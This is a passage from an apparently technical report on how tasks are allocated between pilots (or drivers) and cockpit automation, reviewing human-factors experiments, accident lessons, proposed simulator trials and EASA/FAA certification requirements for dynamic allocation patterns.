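The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warns that pilots submit many incident reports voluntarily, so the number of reports does not indicate how common a problem is across the industry. The group also notes that investigating agencies differ in what they examine, so a factor missing from a report may have been absent or may not have been looked for. Most records describe what went wrong but include little about why it happened or how other crews prevented the same problem. The group found no simple relationship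 between the number of incidents of a given kind and the number of accidents, so a low count of reported confusion would not prove that a design is safe.

The most important limit for the dispute is that accident records contain essentially no experience with the dynamic patterns of Level 2B, which EASA knew only from research. The records show that crews can misunderstand automation whose rules engineers wrote in advance, but not whether crews would do worse if the pattern changed in real time.

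### How often tasks change hands, and when

The more often a task changes hands, the more of the time the operator is wrong about whether the automation holds it. If an operator notices every change three seconds late, they are wrong 5% of the time when the task changes hands every 60 seconds, and 20% of the time when it does so every 15 seconds. When the automation switches on and off this often, the operator may do better to stop tracking it and check the display before every action, though this adds work.

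Scallen, Duley and Hancock (1994), in *Pilot performance and preference for cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, studied such cycles with pilots. Performance and preference are useful for choosing a cycle length, but they don't measure awareness. A pilot can fly accurately and like the arrangement while being wrong about who is controlling the fuel system, as long as nothing goes wrong with the fuel. In Cummings's work on uncrewed vehicles, rapid replanning could overload the operator. This gives a reason to expect that frequent changes have drawbacks, though the automation there was revising plans, not taking over tasks.

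Missed changes are more dangerous than late ones. An operator's expected time in error per flight is roughly n × m × d, where n is the number of reallocations, m is the share the operator misses and d is the average time before the operator discovers a miss. Suppose a phase table produces three reallocations, the crew miss one in ten, and each miss lasts 60 seconds. The expected time in error is then 3 × 0.1 × 60 = 18 seconds per flight. A dynamic pattern with 30 reallocations and the same display would give 180 seconds. To return to 18 seconds, a better display would have to reduce misses to one in 100 or help the crew discover each miss in six seconds on average.

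These numbers are invented, and m may not stay constant as n rises. Crews who see a reallocation every few minutes may become good at spotting it, just as the experienced pilots rarely forgot to engage a mode. They may also stop paying attention to an announcement they hear 30 times a flight. Only measurements could show which effect is stronger. The Georgia Tech simulation led by Johnson measured how often the automation interrupted the pilot and how unpredictable the pilot's work was. But it compared four fixed allocations, and the team left modelling dynamic function allocation to future work.

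The formula also treats every second of error as equally serious. Michael Hildebrandt and Michael Harrison argued in 2003 that timing matters as much as assignment, and the cases here support them. If nobody controls the airspeed for 70 seconds in smooth cruise, the crew will probably have time to recover, but a lapse of the same length before landing destroyed the Asiana aircraft. During the 737's take-off roll, pulling the levers back works at 70 knots but fails at 40, because the autothrottle stops moving the levers at 64.

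Designers can use this by controlling when the system reallocates a task as well as who receives it. Before returning the radio to the pilot, a system could wait until the aircraft has levelled off, or announce the handover 30 seconds ahead so that the pilot can finish something else. Waiting is risky if the automation is about to lose the ability to do the task. It also makes the pattern harder to predict, unless the operator knows how long the system may wait and what will trigger the handover.

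### Cars with several levels of assistance

Drivers can make both errors too, and they usually have no co-pilot to correct them and no training on the particular car. Some cars let the driver use adaptive cruise control alone or add a function that keeps the car in the centre of its lane. If the lane function stops because the markings have worn away, cruise control may still maintain the car's speed and distance. A driver who therefore assumes that the lane function is still working may not take over the steering. This is the first error, and it is easy to make because the two functions feel like one system when both are working.

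Some cars offer a further level, at which the driver may stop watching the road until the car alerts them. At the level below, the driver must keep watching. The car steers, accelerates and brakes at both levels, so the driver cannot tell from its movement who is responsible for monitoring the road. A pilot who forgets that the autopilot is off will at least see the aircraft drift, but a driver who wrongly believes that the car is at the higher level may see nothing unusual until there is an obstacle that the system does not handle.

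Drivers have fewer tasks than pilots, so a car needs fewer indicators to show the whole allocation pattern, but drivers have much less time to look at them. An indicator beside the speedometer can show who must watch the road, but a driver looking at a phone, who most needs that information, is the least likely to see it.

### What a fixed scheme contributes

Under a fixed scheme, operators know which tasks the automation might be holding. If the altitude system can never handle the radio, the pilot never has to wonder who is answering the controller. Operators can learn the complete list of these tasks once, during training, and it will still be correct in an emergency.

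The scheme does not show who has each task now. The Asiana crew knew that the 777's automation could control the airspeed, but they would have been safer believing that it could not. The scheme lists every task as "either" throughout the flight, so the operator still needs current information about who has it.

A bounded scheme can still make it easier to show who currently holds each task. Because the list of tasks is complete, a designer can give each one a permanent place on the display and always show who holds it. When a task changes hands, its entry changes from "automation" to "pilot" instead of disappearing, which avoids the weakness that the glideslope failure exposed. With four tasks, the pilot could take this in at a glance. With 40, the pilot would have to search the display, and the designer would have to choose which entries to emphasise. Supporters of a dynamic pattern are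 therefore right that a bounded scheme helps, if it is small and the display makes use of it.

Such a display would show who is in charge of a task, but not which target the automation is following or what it will do next, so it would answer only one of the three questions that Sarter and Woods asked their pilots. Near Strasbourg, the pilots correctly believed that the autopilot was managing the descent, but they were wrong about its mode. An entry reading "descent: automation" would have been accurate until the crash. An operator who knows the scheme and the pattern can still misunderstand what the automation is doing.

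Anticipating changes is the harder problem with a dynamic pattern. A display could announce the next change, for example "automation takes the radio in 20 seconds". This would work for planned handovers but not for sudden failures, because the system has no advance warning of them.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Existing studies cannot separate the effect of a pattern's unpredictability from the effects of the number of changes or the quality of the display. An experiment could do so by giving two groups of crews the same changes at the same moments. The first group would fly a demanding approach in a simulator with a system that reallocates tasks in real time. The researchers would record each change, turn the recording into a written rule, such as "if the autopilot fails, the automation takes the radio when the controller changes the route", and teach it to the second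 group before they flew the same scenario. Both groups would get the same amount of help from the automation, which Li and colleagues did not control for when they compared their hybrid with other schemes.

Half of each group would have an ordinary mode display, and the other half a display that names the current holder of every task in the scheme. At unannounced moments the researchers would stop the simulator, blank the screens and ask who has each task. Comparing the answers with the actual pattern would give B(t) and P(t) directly. For a scheme of four tasks, a pilot who guessed would get the whole pattern right one time in 16. Because the questions might remind crews to pay attention, other runs would have no interruptions. In those runs, the researchers would make the automation drop a task and time how long the crew took to notice, to measure the first error. They would also record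 every input to a control that the automation was using, to measure the second.

If the crews without a written rule made more errors even with the task display, the critics would be right that a pattern changing in real time surprises operators. If the task display removed the difference between the groups, its supporters would be right that the problem is the display. If the two groups did equally badly with either display, the cause would more likely be the number or timing of the changes, which the researchers could then vary separately.

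An experiment comparing arrangements would need crews with weeks of practice, since trainees made nine of the 11 mode omissions in Sarter and Woods's simulator. It would also need scenarios with reallocations that crews seldom meet. Routine flying alone would probably produce few errors with any arrangement. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots on the 737 had trouble with routine route changes, but 16 would have abandoned the take-off with the autothrottle still applying thrust.

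## Whether operators can still monitor and take over

Operators who know exactly which tasks the automation is doing may still fail to notice when it does one badly, and they may no longer be able to do that task well if they take it back. Supporters of a dynamic pattern believe that moving tasks back and forth guards against both problems by keeping the operator engaged. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a "proper" band, since attention slips when there is too little to do. It cites seven studies for the claim that adaptive automation improves performance and situation awareness, reduces workload, and maintains skills that heavy automation erodes.

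Opponents reply that each reallocation gives the operator more to coordinate. They also argue that reallocation leaves responsibility unclear, because the operator is still accountable for tasks the automation has taken over.

### The cost of high automation when it fails

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 studies of how people perform when automation works and when it fails. O'Hara and Higgins summarise the result as a trade-off. As the degree of automation rises, people and machine together perform better in routine operation but worse after a failure. The degree of automation is higher when the automation has more authority, and when it selects and carries out actions rather than only gathering and analysing information.

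According to Wickens, automation frees operators to attend to other things, so they know less about what it is doing. When the automation fails, they have to work out what has happened, plan a response and carry it out, all at once. The losses become serious beyond a certain degree of automation, and Wickens suggested that designers weigh them against the probability of failure.

Suppose a further step in automation reduces loss by 1 unit per hour in routine operation but adds 500 units each time the automation fails. The step reduces total loss if failures are more than 500 hours apart on average. In a plant that runs day and night and has a failure every week, it would prevent 168 units of loss a week and add 500. Such an average is a poor guide where a single failure could destroy an aircraft.

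An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in 2001 shows the trade-off. Students ran a simulated environmental control system with an aid for managing faults. At its lowest level, the aid guided them in finding a fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. At the highest level, it also carried out the actions unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In 10% of trials the aid gave no support, and students coped better if they had been using the lowest level, partly because they sampled the available information differently at each level.

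These studies compare fixed arrangements, and they mostly vary how much of a task the automation performs rather than which tasks it performs. They show what goes wrong when operators have little to do with a task for a long time. A designer could respond by automating less of the task or by returning it to the operator from time to time.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the second response in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Their participants, who were not professional pilots, flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while the automation handled engine status, and they had to detect the automation's failures.

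Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only the people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then performed the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more afterward. O'Hara and Higgins report an improvement of about 66%.

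This experiment is the supporters' best evidence. When O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the research in 2020, they found no other experiment that specifically tested how adaptive automation affects the handling of failures. But in the first group, the change came at a preset time and was the same for everyone. This report defines that as a predefined pattern, and an airline could write the same manual period into a phase table. Only the second group had a pattern that depended on what happened during the session, and it could change only once for each person before changing back. Parasuraman and colleagues report that both methods improved monitoring, so the experiment is clearer evidence for giving tasks back to operators than for deciding in real time when to do so.

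The experiment does not show why the manual period helped. Doing the task may have refreshed people's sense of what normal readings look like, or the handover may have reminded them that the engines mattered. A group that received a reminder but no manual control would have distinguished between these explanations. The results also cover only the 40 minutes of automation after the manual period, and they concern only noticing a failure, the first step in taking over.

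### Fixed and changing allocations compared

Other experiments measured workload and awareness while the automation was working. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) combined intermediate levels of automation with shifting control between person and machine over time, two approaches that researchers had mostly studied separately. Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while doing a monitoring task, and control changed on a preset schedule.

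According to O'Hara and Higgins, the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness and performance on the main task. Performance was best at low levels, and awareness was best at intermediate levels. Moving control back and forth mainly affected workload and performance on the monitoring task. The study therefore offers supporters less evidence about awareness than its place among the seven citations suggests. In Kaber and Riley's 1999 experiment, a decline on a secondary task triggered help with the main one. This experiment also shows that well-timed help is useful, but it doesn't establish whether people can manage once the help stops.

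Hilburn's 1997 study of air traffic controllers compared a decision aid that switched according to workload with fixed manual work and fixed automation. Pupil diameter, which grows with mental effort, was about the same under heavy traffic in the two fixed arrangements, perhaps because it had reached its limit. The physiological data suggested that shifting tasks could keep workload under control. Hilburn noted that the preliminary evidence for better monitoring and better retention of manual skills came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Controllers mainly make decisions, so these benefits may not carry over to them.

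In an experiment in *Military Psychology* (Parasuraman, 2009), people supervised several uncrewed vehicles, and the adaptive automation responded when they became worse at detecting changes. Compared with manual control, both fixed and adaptive automation improved change detection and situation awareness and lowered workload. Adaptive automation improved change detection and lowered workload more than fixed automation did.

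O'Hara and Higgins describe further comparisons, all of them with students:

| Experiment | Work | What changed the allocation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebok and colleagues, 2003 | Tracking task | Brain signals of rising workload | Better tracking and lower workload than with help on a copied schedule or at random |
| Di Nocera and colleagues, 2007 | The video game Tetris | A preset schedule | Switching in either direction disrupted play |
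| Cosenzo and colleagues, 2010 | Reconnaissance with an uncrewed ground vehicle | Number of targets | Threat detection suffered less than with fixed automation when the load rose; change detection did not differ |
| Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2011 | Similar reconnaissance | Task demands | Switching harmed performance under high load |
| De Visser and Parasuraman, 2011 | Supervising several uncrewed vehicles | Number of vehicles | Same target detection as with fixed automation, but better awareness and lower workload |

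The 2003 experiment has the best control group for judging real-time changes. One group got help when their own brain signals showed rising workload, and another got help on the same schedule regardless of workload. The first group did better, so the benefit came from the timing of the help. But the experiment measured tracking with help available and did not test what happened when the help failed.

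The experiments from 2007 and 2011 support the opponents' complaint about coordination. Switching took attention, and in the reconnaissance task it did the most harm when people were already busy, which is when supporters most want tasks reallocated. Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a system should wait briefly before switching to check that the higher demand lasts. This would prevent some needless changes but delay the help.

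The 2025 meta-analysis *Teaming with Technology* pools 35 studies published since 2000 and reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 and safety by about 0.30, and it reduced workload by about 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, the safety effect means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of the comparison group. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so the true effect could be close to zero.

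Because the comparison groups had either fixed automation or none, some of the benefit may come from having automation at all. O'Hara and Higgins saw the same flaw in several individual studies. The safety figure also combines responses to failures with measures of situation awareness, so it is weak evidence of how well people take over.

### Automating part of a task

A designer can also keep operators involved by automating only part of a task and leaving the division fixed. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tried this with 12 pilots in a single-seat simulator. They followed a marked flight path, watched five lights and four gauges, and attacked ground targets. They always did the first two jobs by hand. In one six-minute trial, the automation found and identified the targets, chose the weapons and fired them. In another,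 the automation still found and identified the targets and chose the weapons, but the pilot fired them.

The pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept control of firing, and in 3.81 seconds when the automation fired. Hancock thinks they watched the centre of the display more closely when the automation fired, because it could release a weapon there without their consent, and so were slower to see the lights at the edge. The experiment did not track their eye movements to confirm this.

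Full automation let pilots follow the flight path more accurately than partial automation did. Hancock also concludes that both forms were more accurate than manual control, but the averages in the text show a larger error with automation (1.37) than with manual control (1.19). The size of that benefit is therefore uncertain.

In each automated trial, the automation chose the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets. Under full automation, pilots missed the mistake only once. This seems better than the poor detection in 1996, but Hancock had told the pilots that he would ask how many targets the automation destroyed correctly, and they had to stay alert for only six minutes. On an ordinary flight, nobody asks pilots about each automated action, and they may go months without seeing a mistake.

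Opponents of dynamic patterns can use the experiment to argue that a pilot can stay involved without any task changing hands during the flight, as long as the pilot keeps the critical step, such as firing, and the automation does the rest. Hancock recommends keeping direct human control over the most critical parts of a task, but his partial automation also reduced flying accuracy somewhat, and a designer would have to decide which mattered more.

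### Responsibility without authority

When the automation fired, the pilots remained responsible for the result but did not control the action. Hancock expected this to raise their mental workload, since earlier research had linked stress to having responsibility without control. Questionnaires showed no difference in workload, possibly because the trials were short or the pilots found the work easy.

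The same mismatch between authority and responsibility arises at EASA's Level 2, where the operator stays accountable for every task given to the automation. "Authority" here means carrying out the task, which is narrower than EASA's definition, deciding without approval.

Hancock's own example is an aircraft that holds its height automatically while the pilot steers left and right. The pilot is free of one control task but has to check that the automation is holding the height, because an error could be fatal. EASA's altitude system would have the same effect on each of its four tasks, as this illustration shows:

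| Task | The pilot's work when the pilot has it | The pilot's work when the automation has it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the horizontal control surfaces | Raise or lower the nose | Check that the nose position suits the climb or descent |
| Extend or retract the flaps | Move the lever at the right speed | Compare the flap position with the airspeed |
| Set the reference altitude and engage the autopilot | Enter the altitude and engage | Compare the entered altitude with the controller's instruction |
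| Set the thrust | Move the levers | Watch the airspeed and engine readings |

Each reallocation to the automation replaces an entry in the middle column with the one beside it. If the scheme S contains four tasks, the pilot always has four things to attend to, performing the tasks in S minus P(t) and monitoring those in P(t). Monitoring usually takes less effort from minute to minute, but people are bad at keeping it up for long periods.

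A Georgia Tech team led by Johnson applied this reasoning in a simulation. For each allocation, the team listed who had responsibility and who had authority for each function. Where the two did not match, it added the monitoring that the pilot would have to do. It then counted these monitoring actions during a simulated arrival and recorded how long they took, separately from the pilot's other monitoring. Engineers can use these measurements to see whether a handover reduces the pilot's work or only changes the kind of work.

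A list made on paper can miss some of this work, particularly when the parties' actions are tightly coupled, as Pritchett and her colleagues note in *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation*. For example, if the automation controls thrust and the pilot controls pitch, a pilot who sees the airspeed fall has to work out whether the thrust is too low or the nose is too high.

The mismatch is a weaker argument against dynamic patterns than opponents suggest, because a pilot whose thrust is automated for the whole flight has the mismatch throughout. Under a dynamic pattern, the list of things to watch also keeps changing. With the three-phase table, a crew can practise one routine of instrument checks for each phase. If any of the 16 patterns could occur, the pilot would have to rebuild the routine after each change, possibly while dealing with whatever caused it.

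Research on AI-based assistants raises the same problem. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions or actions, so it is unclear how responsibility is distributed within a team. They recommend combining clear roles with roles that members can exchange as conditions change.

EASA's guidance makes clear who is accountable for the operation, even if roles are exchanged, but it is less clear whether the operator had a fair chance to prevent a mistake. Suppose Proxima takes over the flaps while the pilot is talking to the controller and sets them wrongly two seconds later. The pilot is accountable but could hardly have caught the error.

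### Staying competent in every task

The operator must be able to do every task in the scheme, including those that the automation almost always performs. If the altitude system fails completely, the pilot must take back all four tasks at once, including any that the pilot has not done for months.

A 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives some evidence that these skills fade. Students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, either by hand or with one of three aids. The most automated aid diagnosed faults and carried out the repairs once the student approved. When the aid later failed, only students who had used this version showed signs of having lost the skill of controlling the system by hand. Whichever aid they used, students had also followed its wrong advice in about half of the cases where they could have. An operator can thus lose the habit of checking the automation's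 diagnosis while still carrying out the repairs.

Supporters expect a changing pattern to preserve skills because it gives operators regular practice. There is very little direct evidence for this. None of the 35 studies in *Teaming with Technology* measured long-term skill retention, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. A 2003 study by Ryser found that trainees at a simulated chemical plant understood the automation's role better after working with several levels of it, but this doesn't show that they could run the plant by hand.

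Workload triggers also may not provide the right practice. A system that takes tasks when the pilot is busy and returns them when workload is low lets the pilot practise only in easy conditions. The pilot might set the thrust every day in smooth cruise but never during a difficult approach, where a failure would be most dangerous. A pilot who flies 600 hours a year and sets the thrust manually for 1% of that time would get six hours of practice, perhaps none of it under pressure.

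A predefined pattern can have the same fault. In the phase table, the automation always sets the thrust, so the pilot gets no practice at setting it on a normal flight. But an airline can see this from the table and schedule training in advance. With a dynamic pattern, two pilots on the same type of aircraft could have very different amounts of practice, and their airline would have to record which tasks each had performed, for how long and in what conditions.

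Because the scheme is fixed, an airline can list all the skills its pilots need to maintain and check each pilot against that list. It could test the tasks both separately and together. However, the scheme doesn't give pilots practice. Each task a manufacturer adds to the scheme makes the automation more flexible, but it also makes training more demanding because operators have another skill to maintain. If operators cannot realistically stay competent in a task, the manufacturer should not count on them to take it back.

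### From the laboratory to ordinary flights

Much of this evidence comes from inexperienced people doing simplified work. Most of the studies O'Hara and Higgins reviewed used students with little training, and many used simple desktop versions of systems such as uncrewed vehicles or air traffic control. Real operators work in trained crews with far more complex displays. In *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation*, Scallen and Hancock (2001) tested pilots in a simulation with several tasks and described the systematic research on changing allocation as sparse.

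Hancock's pilots showed fewer significant changes between conditions than undergraduates had in earlier studies. He warned that some of the field's knowledge may reflect temporary effects in people who are new to the task. If so, the harm that fixed automation does to monitoring and the benefit of giving tasks back could both be smaller than the experiments suggest. Students also have no long-established skills to lose, so testing them reveals little about how professionals' skills decline over several years.

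Newer research has not removed the problem. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. Most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings.

Experimenters also make automation fail far more often than it does in service, because otherwise they would have no failures to measure. The 2001 fault-finding aid failed in one trial in ten, and Hancock's automation made a mistake every six minutes. People who see failures this often have good reason to keep watching. Operators of reliable automation trust it more and monitor it less, so the laboratory results may understate how poorly they would detect a rare failure. The studies that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed also did not examine gradual degradation, in which the automation keeps working but less well. This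 may be harder to notice than a complete failure.

Records from ordinary flights would avoid these faults, but failures are so rare that collecting enough records would take a long time. Suppose crews handle 10% of failures badly under a fixed pattern and 5% under a dynamic one. Researchers would need about 430 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the automation fails once in 10,000 flights, each group would need about 4.3 million flights.

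Airlines could get an answer sooner by combining flight records with the simulator checks that pilots already take. They would randomly assign crews to a fixed pattern, a fixed pattern with scheduled manual periods, or a dynamic pattern for a year or more. An aviation authority would first have to accept all three for passenger flights. The aircraft would log every reallocation, how long each pilot held each task, and how busy the flight was at the time.

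At the next check, each crew would face an unannounced failure in a task the automation normally performs. The failure would be complete for some crews and gradual for others. Examiners would measure how quickly each crew noticed the failure, how quickly they regained control, and how accurately they then flew. The examiners would need to hide the time and type of failure, since pilots expect trouble in a simulator.

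If crews with scheduled manual periods did as well as crews with a dynamic pattern, and both did better than crews with the plain fixed pattern, the improvement would probably come from practice, which airlines could provide without changing the allocation in real time. If the dynamic group did better than both other groups, that would be evidence that the timing of the changes also matters. If it did worse than the plain fixed group despite more manual practice, the opponents would be right that the burden of coordination outweighs the benefit of practice.

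## What certifying a dynamic pattern requires

Airlines could run such a trial only if an authority had already accepted a dynamic pattern for passenger flights. For a predefined pattern, a manufacturer can give the authority a table and show that each column is safe. If the pattern is dynamic, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft stays safe whichever pattern the system and the pilot arrive at, and however they reach it. Supporters think this is possible because the fixed scheme lets engineers list every pattern, even though they cannot say when each will occur, but opponents doubt that present methods are adequate to show it.

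### The existing rule for cockpit equipment

In Europe, the system would have to meet CS 25.1302, which covers cockpit equipment in large aeroplanes and follows a more general rule in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The manufacturer must show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the equipment, both on its own and in combination with the rest of the cockpit. The crew must have the controls and information they need, in a clear and usable form, and the equipment must help them manage their mistakes. Where the equipment's behaviour affects the crew's work, it must be "predictable and unambiguous" and let them intervene in a way that suits the task.

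The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) introduced the American counterpart. The two conditions on behaviour have almost the same wording in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) describes one acceptable way to show compliance.

EASA explains that some automation had become too complex, or changed mode in ways that crews did not understand or expect, and that this had contributed to accidents. Authorities had sometimes accepted designs known to cause errors, on the assumption that training or procedures would make up for them. EASA now considers this often inappropriate. A manufacturer may assume that crews are trained on the system, but it cannot use that training to justify a confusing design.

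### What "predictable" means

EASA explains that crews should know enough about what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely, but they do not have to know its internal logic. EASA also accepts mode changes the crew did not command, as long as the display makes the crew aware of them. Supporters of dynamic patterns could argue that an announced reallocation might be acceptable for the same reason.

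One objection is that the rule is about what will happen, and an announcement only tells the crew what has happened. EASA wants displays to show what the automation is doing, what it is trying to achieve, and what it will do next. A system that reallocates tasks according to a hidden workload estimate cannot display its next change before it has selected one. EASA also recommends few modes and few transitions between them, and says that the action for engaging or disengaging a mode should not depend on which mode is engaged. By the same reasoning, a pilot should be able to take back control of the thrust with the same action in every pattern.

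The opponent's reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't exclude every dynamic pattern. The rule covers behaviour that crews need to anticipate to operate the aircraft safely. Proxima may mildly annoy the pilot by starting a checklist at an unexpected moment, but extending the flaps unexpectedly changes how the aircraft flies. Whether a dynamic pattern is predictable enough therefore depends on which tasks are in the scheme.

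Intervention is easier to provide, because the pilot can have a button that disconnects everything. The manufacturer still has to show that it has identified all the situations in which the pilot may need to intervene. If it does this by analysis, EASA lets it establish completeness either by agreeing with the agency on how broad and deep the analysis must be or by proposing a method that is inherently complete.

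### Hazards of tasks, patterns and reallocations

Engineers can begin such an analysis by asking, for each task in the scheme, what would happen if its holder left it undone, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time. They then rate each result on aviation's usual scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. In the altitude system, extending the flaps at too high a speed could damage them, and leaving the thrust at idle could let the aircraft slow until it stalls. This step is the same for predefined and dynamic patterns, and each new task adds only one item.

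The next step is to examine each permitted pattern. EASA wants functions allocated so that crews can complete their own tasks within an acceptable workload, without undue concentration or fatigue, and notice failures in time. This applies in emergencies too, and EASA points out that emergency tasks come on top of the normal ones. A pilot dealing with an engine fire still has to fly, navigate and talk to the controller. A pattern that is manageable in quiet cruise may therefore be unacceptable if it could still be in use when an engine catches fire.

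In its guidance on machine learning, EASA asks for something similar for the automation. For each potential pattern, the manufacturer should ensure that the system has the data it needs and has had it long enough to form an accurate picture. Automation that takes over the flaps mid-approach may not have been following the airspeed closely until then. One solution is to supply it with data for the whole scheme at all times, whichever tasks it has.

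The last step is to examine each reallocation, including what happens if it stops halfway. For a single task such as the flaps, the result depends on the order of events:

| How the handover works | Who has the flaps if it stops halfway |
|---|---|
| The giver lets go, then the receiver takes over | Nobody |
| The receiver takes over, then the giver lets go | Both |
| The giver keeps the flaps until the receiver accepts, and a single record then changes | The giver |

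If a handover is not completed, it is usually safest for the giver to keep the task. But this leaves the flaps with a giver that cannot operate them if, for example, the handover began because the pilot lost consciousness or the automation lost its airspeed data. Engineers therefore have to decide, for each possible reason for a handover, what should happen if it is not completed.

A reallocation of several tasks can also stop partway. Suppose the automation returns the control surfaces and the flaps after the climb, and the pilot accepts the flaps but is interrupted before accepting the surfaces. This leaves the aircraft in an unintended allocation pattern, which also has to be safe.

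If all four altitude tasks can move freely, this analysis has 260 items: 4 tasks, 16 patterns and 240 changes between patterns. A manufacturer can avoid examining each one by forbidding some patterns, proving that certain properties hold in every pattern, or testing a sample.

### Forbidding some patterns

Suppose the manufacturer of the altitude system adopts three rules. The automation may have the control surfaces only if it also has the thrust, because raising the nose slows the aircraft. It may have the flaps only if it has the thrust, because the safe flap setting depends on speed. It may set the reference altitude only if it has the surfaces, so that it never sets an altitude for the pilot to fly by hand.

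These rules leave seven patterns, including the three in the earlier phase table. If only one task may move at a time, there are 16 possible changes. Letting the pilot disconnect everything at once adds five more, for a total of 21. The analysis now has 32 items instead of 260, few enough for engineers to examine one by one and perhaps for crews to practise.

The rules have a drawback when something fails. Suppose the automation is controlling the surfaces, flaps and thrust, and then loses the ability to set the thrust. The rules make it return all three tasks to the pilot, even though it could still do the other two. A manufacturer could permit an extra pattern for this case, but each exception reduces the simplicity that the rules provide. Before forbidding a pattern, the manufacturer should at least check which tasks the pilot would have to take over after each likely failure.

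### Proving that every task has one holder

Engineers can prove some properties for all patterns at once. The most useful one here is that every task always has exactly one holder, which rules out "nobody" and "both" in the handover table.

A proof needs a precise model of the handover. In this illustration, each task has a single record naming who holds it, and either the pilot or the automation can offer a task to the other. The giver keeps the task until the receiver accepts, and then the receiver's name replaces the giver's on the record. The pilot can also disconnect the automation, which replaces any other name on the records with the pilot's. Each record has one name at the start of the flight. Offers change no records, and acceptances and disconnection only replace one name with another, so each task always has exactly one name on its record. This argument holds for any number of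 tasks and doesn't depend on why either party makes an offer.

Other properties are easier to get wrong. Suppose the system checks each offer against the three rules when someone makes it, and the automation has only the thrust. The pilot offers the automation the control surfaces while the automation offers the thrust back to the pilot. The rules allow each offer on its own, but if both are accepted, the automation has the surfaces without the thrust, which the rules forbid.

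A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, would find this sequence. The manufacturer could then correct the design by allowing only one open offer at a time. The corrected model has 23 states, seven for the patterns with no offer open and 16 in which one of the single-task changes is waiting for an answer. The program can check all of them, so the check is complete, at least for the model.

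The proof doesn't cover whether the holder can do the task or is doing it. In the last minute of the Asiana flight, airspeed had exactly one holder in this formal sense until the aircraft hit the seawall. It was the pilot's task because the autothrottle was in HOLD.

A modeller could add what the pilot believes about each of the four tasks, which would increase the model to at most 368 states. If the modeller assumes that pilots notice every announcement, the program will confirm that the pilot's belief always matches the record, but if pilots can miss one, it will produce a case in which the belief is wrong. Neither result shows how often real pilots miss announcements. The proof also leaves out time, so an offer could stay open for two seconds or ten minutes, and somebody still has to show that the software in the aircraft behaves like the model.

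### Sampling in a simulator

Crews in a simulator can provide evidence about what people notice, but they can fly only some of the cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reallocation in 1,000 goes wrong, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 in a row without a failure. Showing this separately for each of the 21 permitted changes would take about 63,000 reallocations, or 3,150 hours of flying at 20 reallocations an hour. Showing it for all 240 changes would take 36,000 hours.

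Simulated pilots could do this overnight, but the results would depend on how accurately the software represents people. A sensible programme would use the simulated pilots to find bad combinations, then test the worst ones with real crews. It would concentrate on tasks with severe hazards, handovers close to the ground and failures during a handover, since a random sample would consist mostly of uneventful changes.

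EASA treats such tests with crews as a way to discover possible errors that a change in design or training might address. It doesn't ask for an error rate. It considers criteria for error frequency infeasible, and notes that nobody has a validated method for reliably predicting how likely crew errors are or all the sequences of events they may lead to. Crews may make no errors simply because the scenarios were too easy, and any errors they do make may be due to the design, the training or an unrealistically hard scenario.

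Tests can show that a dynamic pattern is bad more convincingly than they can show that it is good. The same is true of a predefined pattern, but the crew can at least fly every change in its table many times.

The manufacturer also has to show that crews can manage the errors that remain. A pilot who accepts the wrong task should be able to notice the mistake and hand the task back. EASA mentions "undo" functions and displaying a new flight plan for review before it takes effect. A system could display a proposed pattern in the same way. But EASA warns that too many protections can become a nuisance, and crews may then find ways around them. Having to confirm every handover could have this effect.

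### EASA's objectives for human-AI teaming

CS 25.1302 was written for cockpit equipment in general. EASA's guidance on machine learning adds nine objectives for human-AI teaming, intended for collaboration (Level 2B). EASA expects Level 2A systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems and sets much lighter teaming requirements for them. Their feedback must come early enough for the operator to double-check or veto their actions.

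For Level 2B, EASA wants a system that can do the following:

| Objective | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation, including the operator's state |
| HF-02 | Reinforce the operator's situation awareness |
| HF-03 | Support situation awareness that it shares with the operator |
| HF-04 | Ask the operator for a cross-check where procedures require one |
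| HF-05 | Notice a poor strategy in a complex but normal situation, argue for a better one, and act on a refusal |
| HF-06 | Diagnose a problem in an abnormal situation and explain its cause, a remedy and the consequences |
| HF-07 | Detect poor decisions by the operator when time is short, then alert and assist |
| HF-08 | Propose alternative solutions and support its position |
| HF-09 | Change the allocation pattern or accept a change to it |

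Only HF-09 is directly about reallocation, but it relies on several of the others. EASA says that the operator and the system must each know how well the other understands the situation, so that both can react to a change in real time. The system can display its representation of the situation, but it gets no comparable report from the pilot. It has to infer what the pilot understands, with all the problems that Vogl found in reading an operator's state from sensors.

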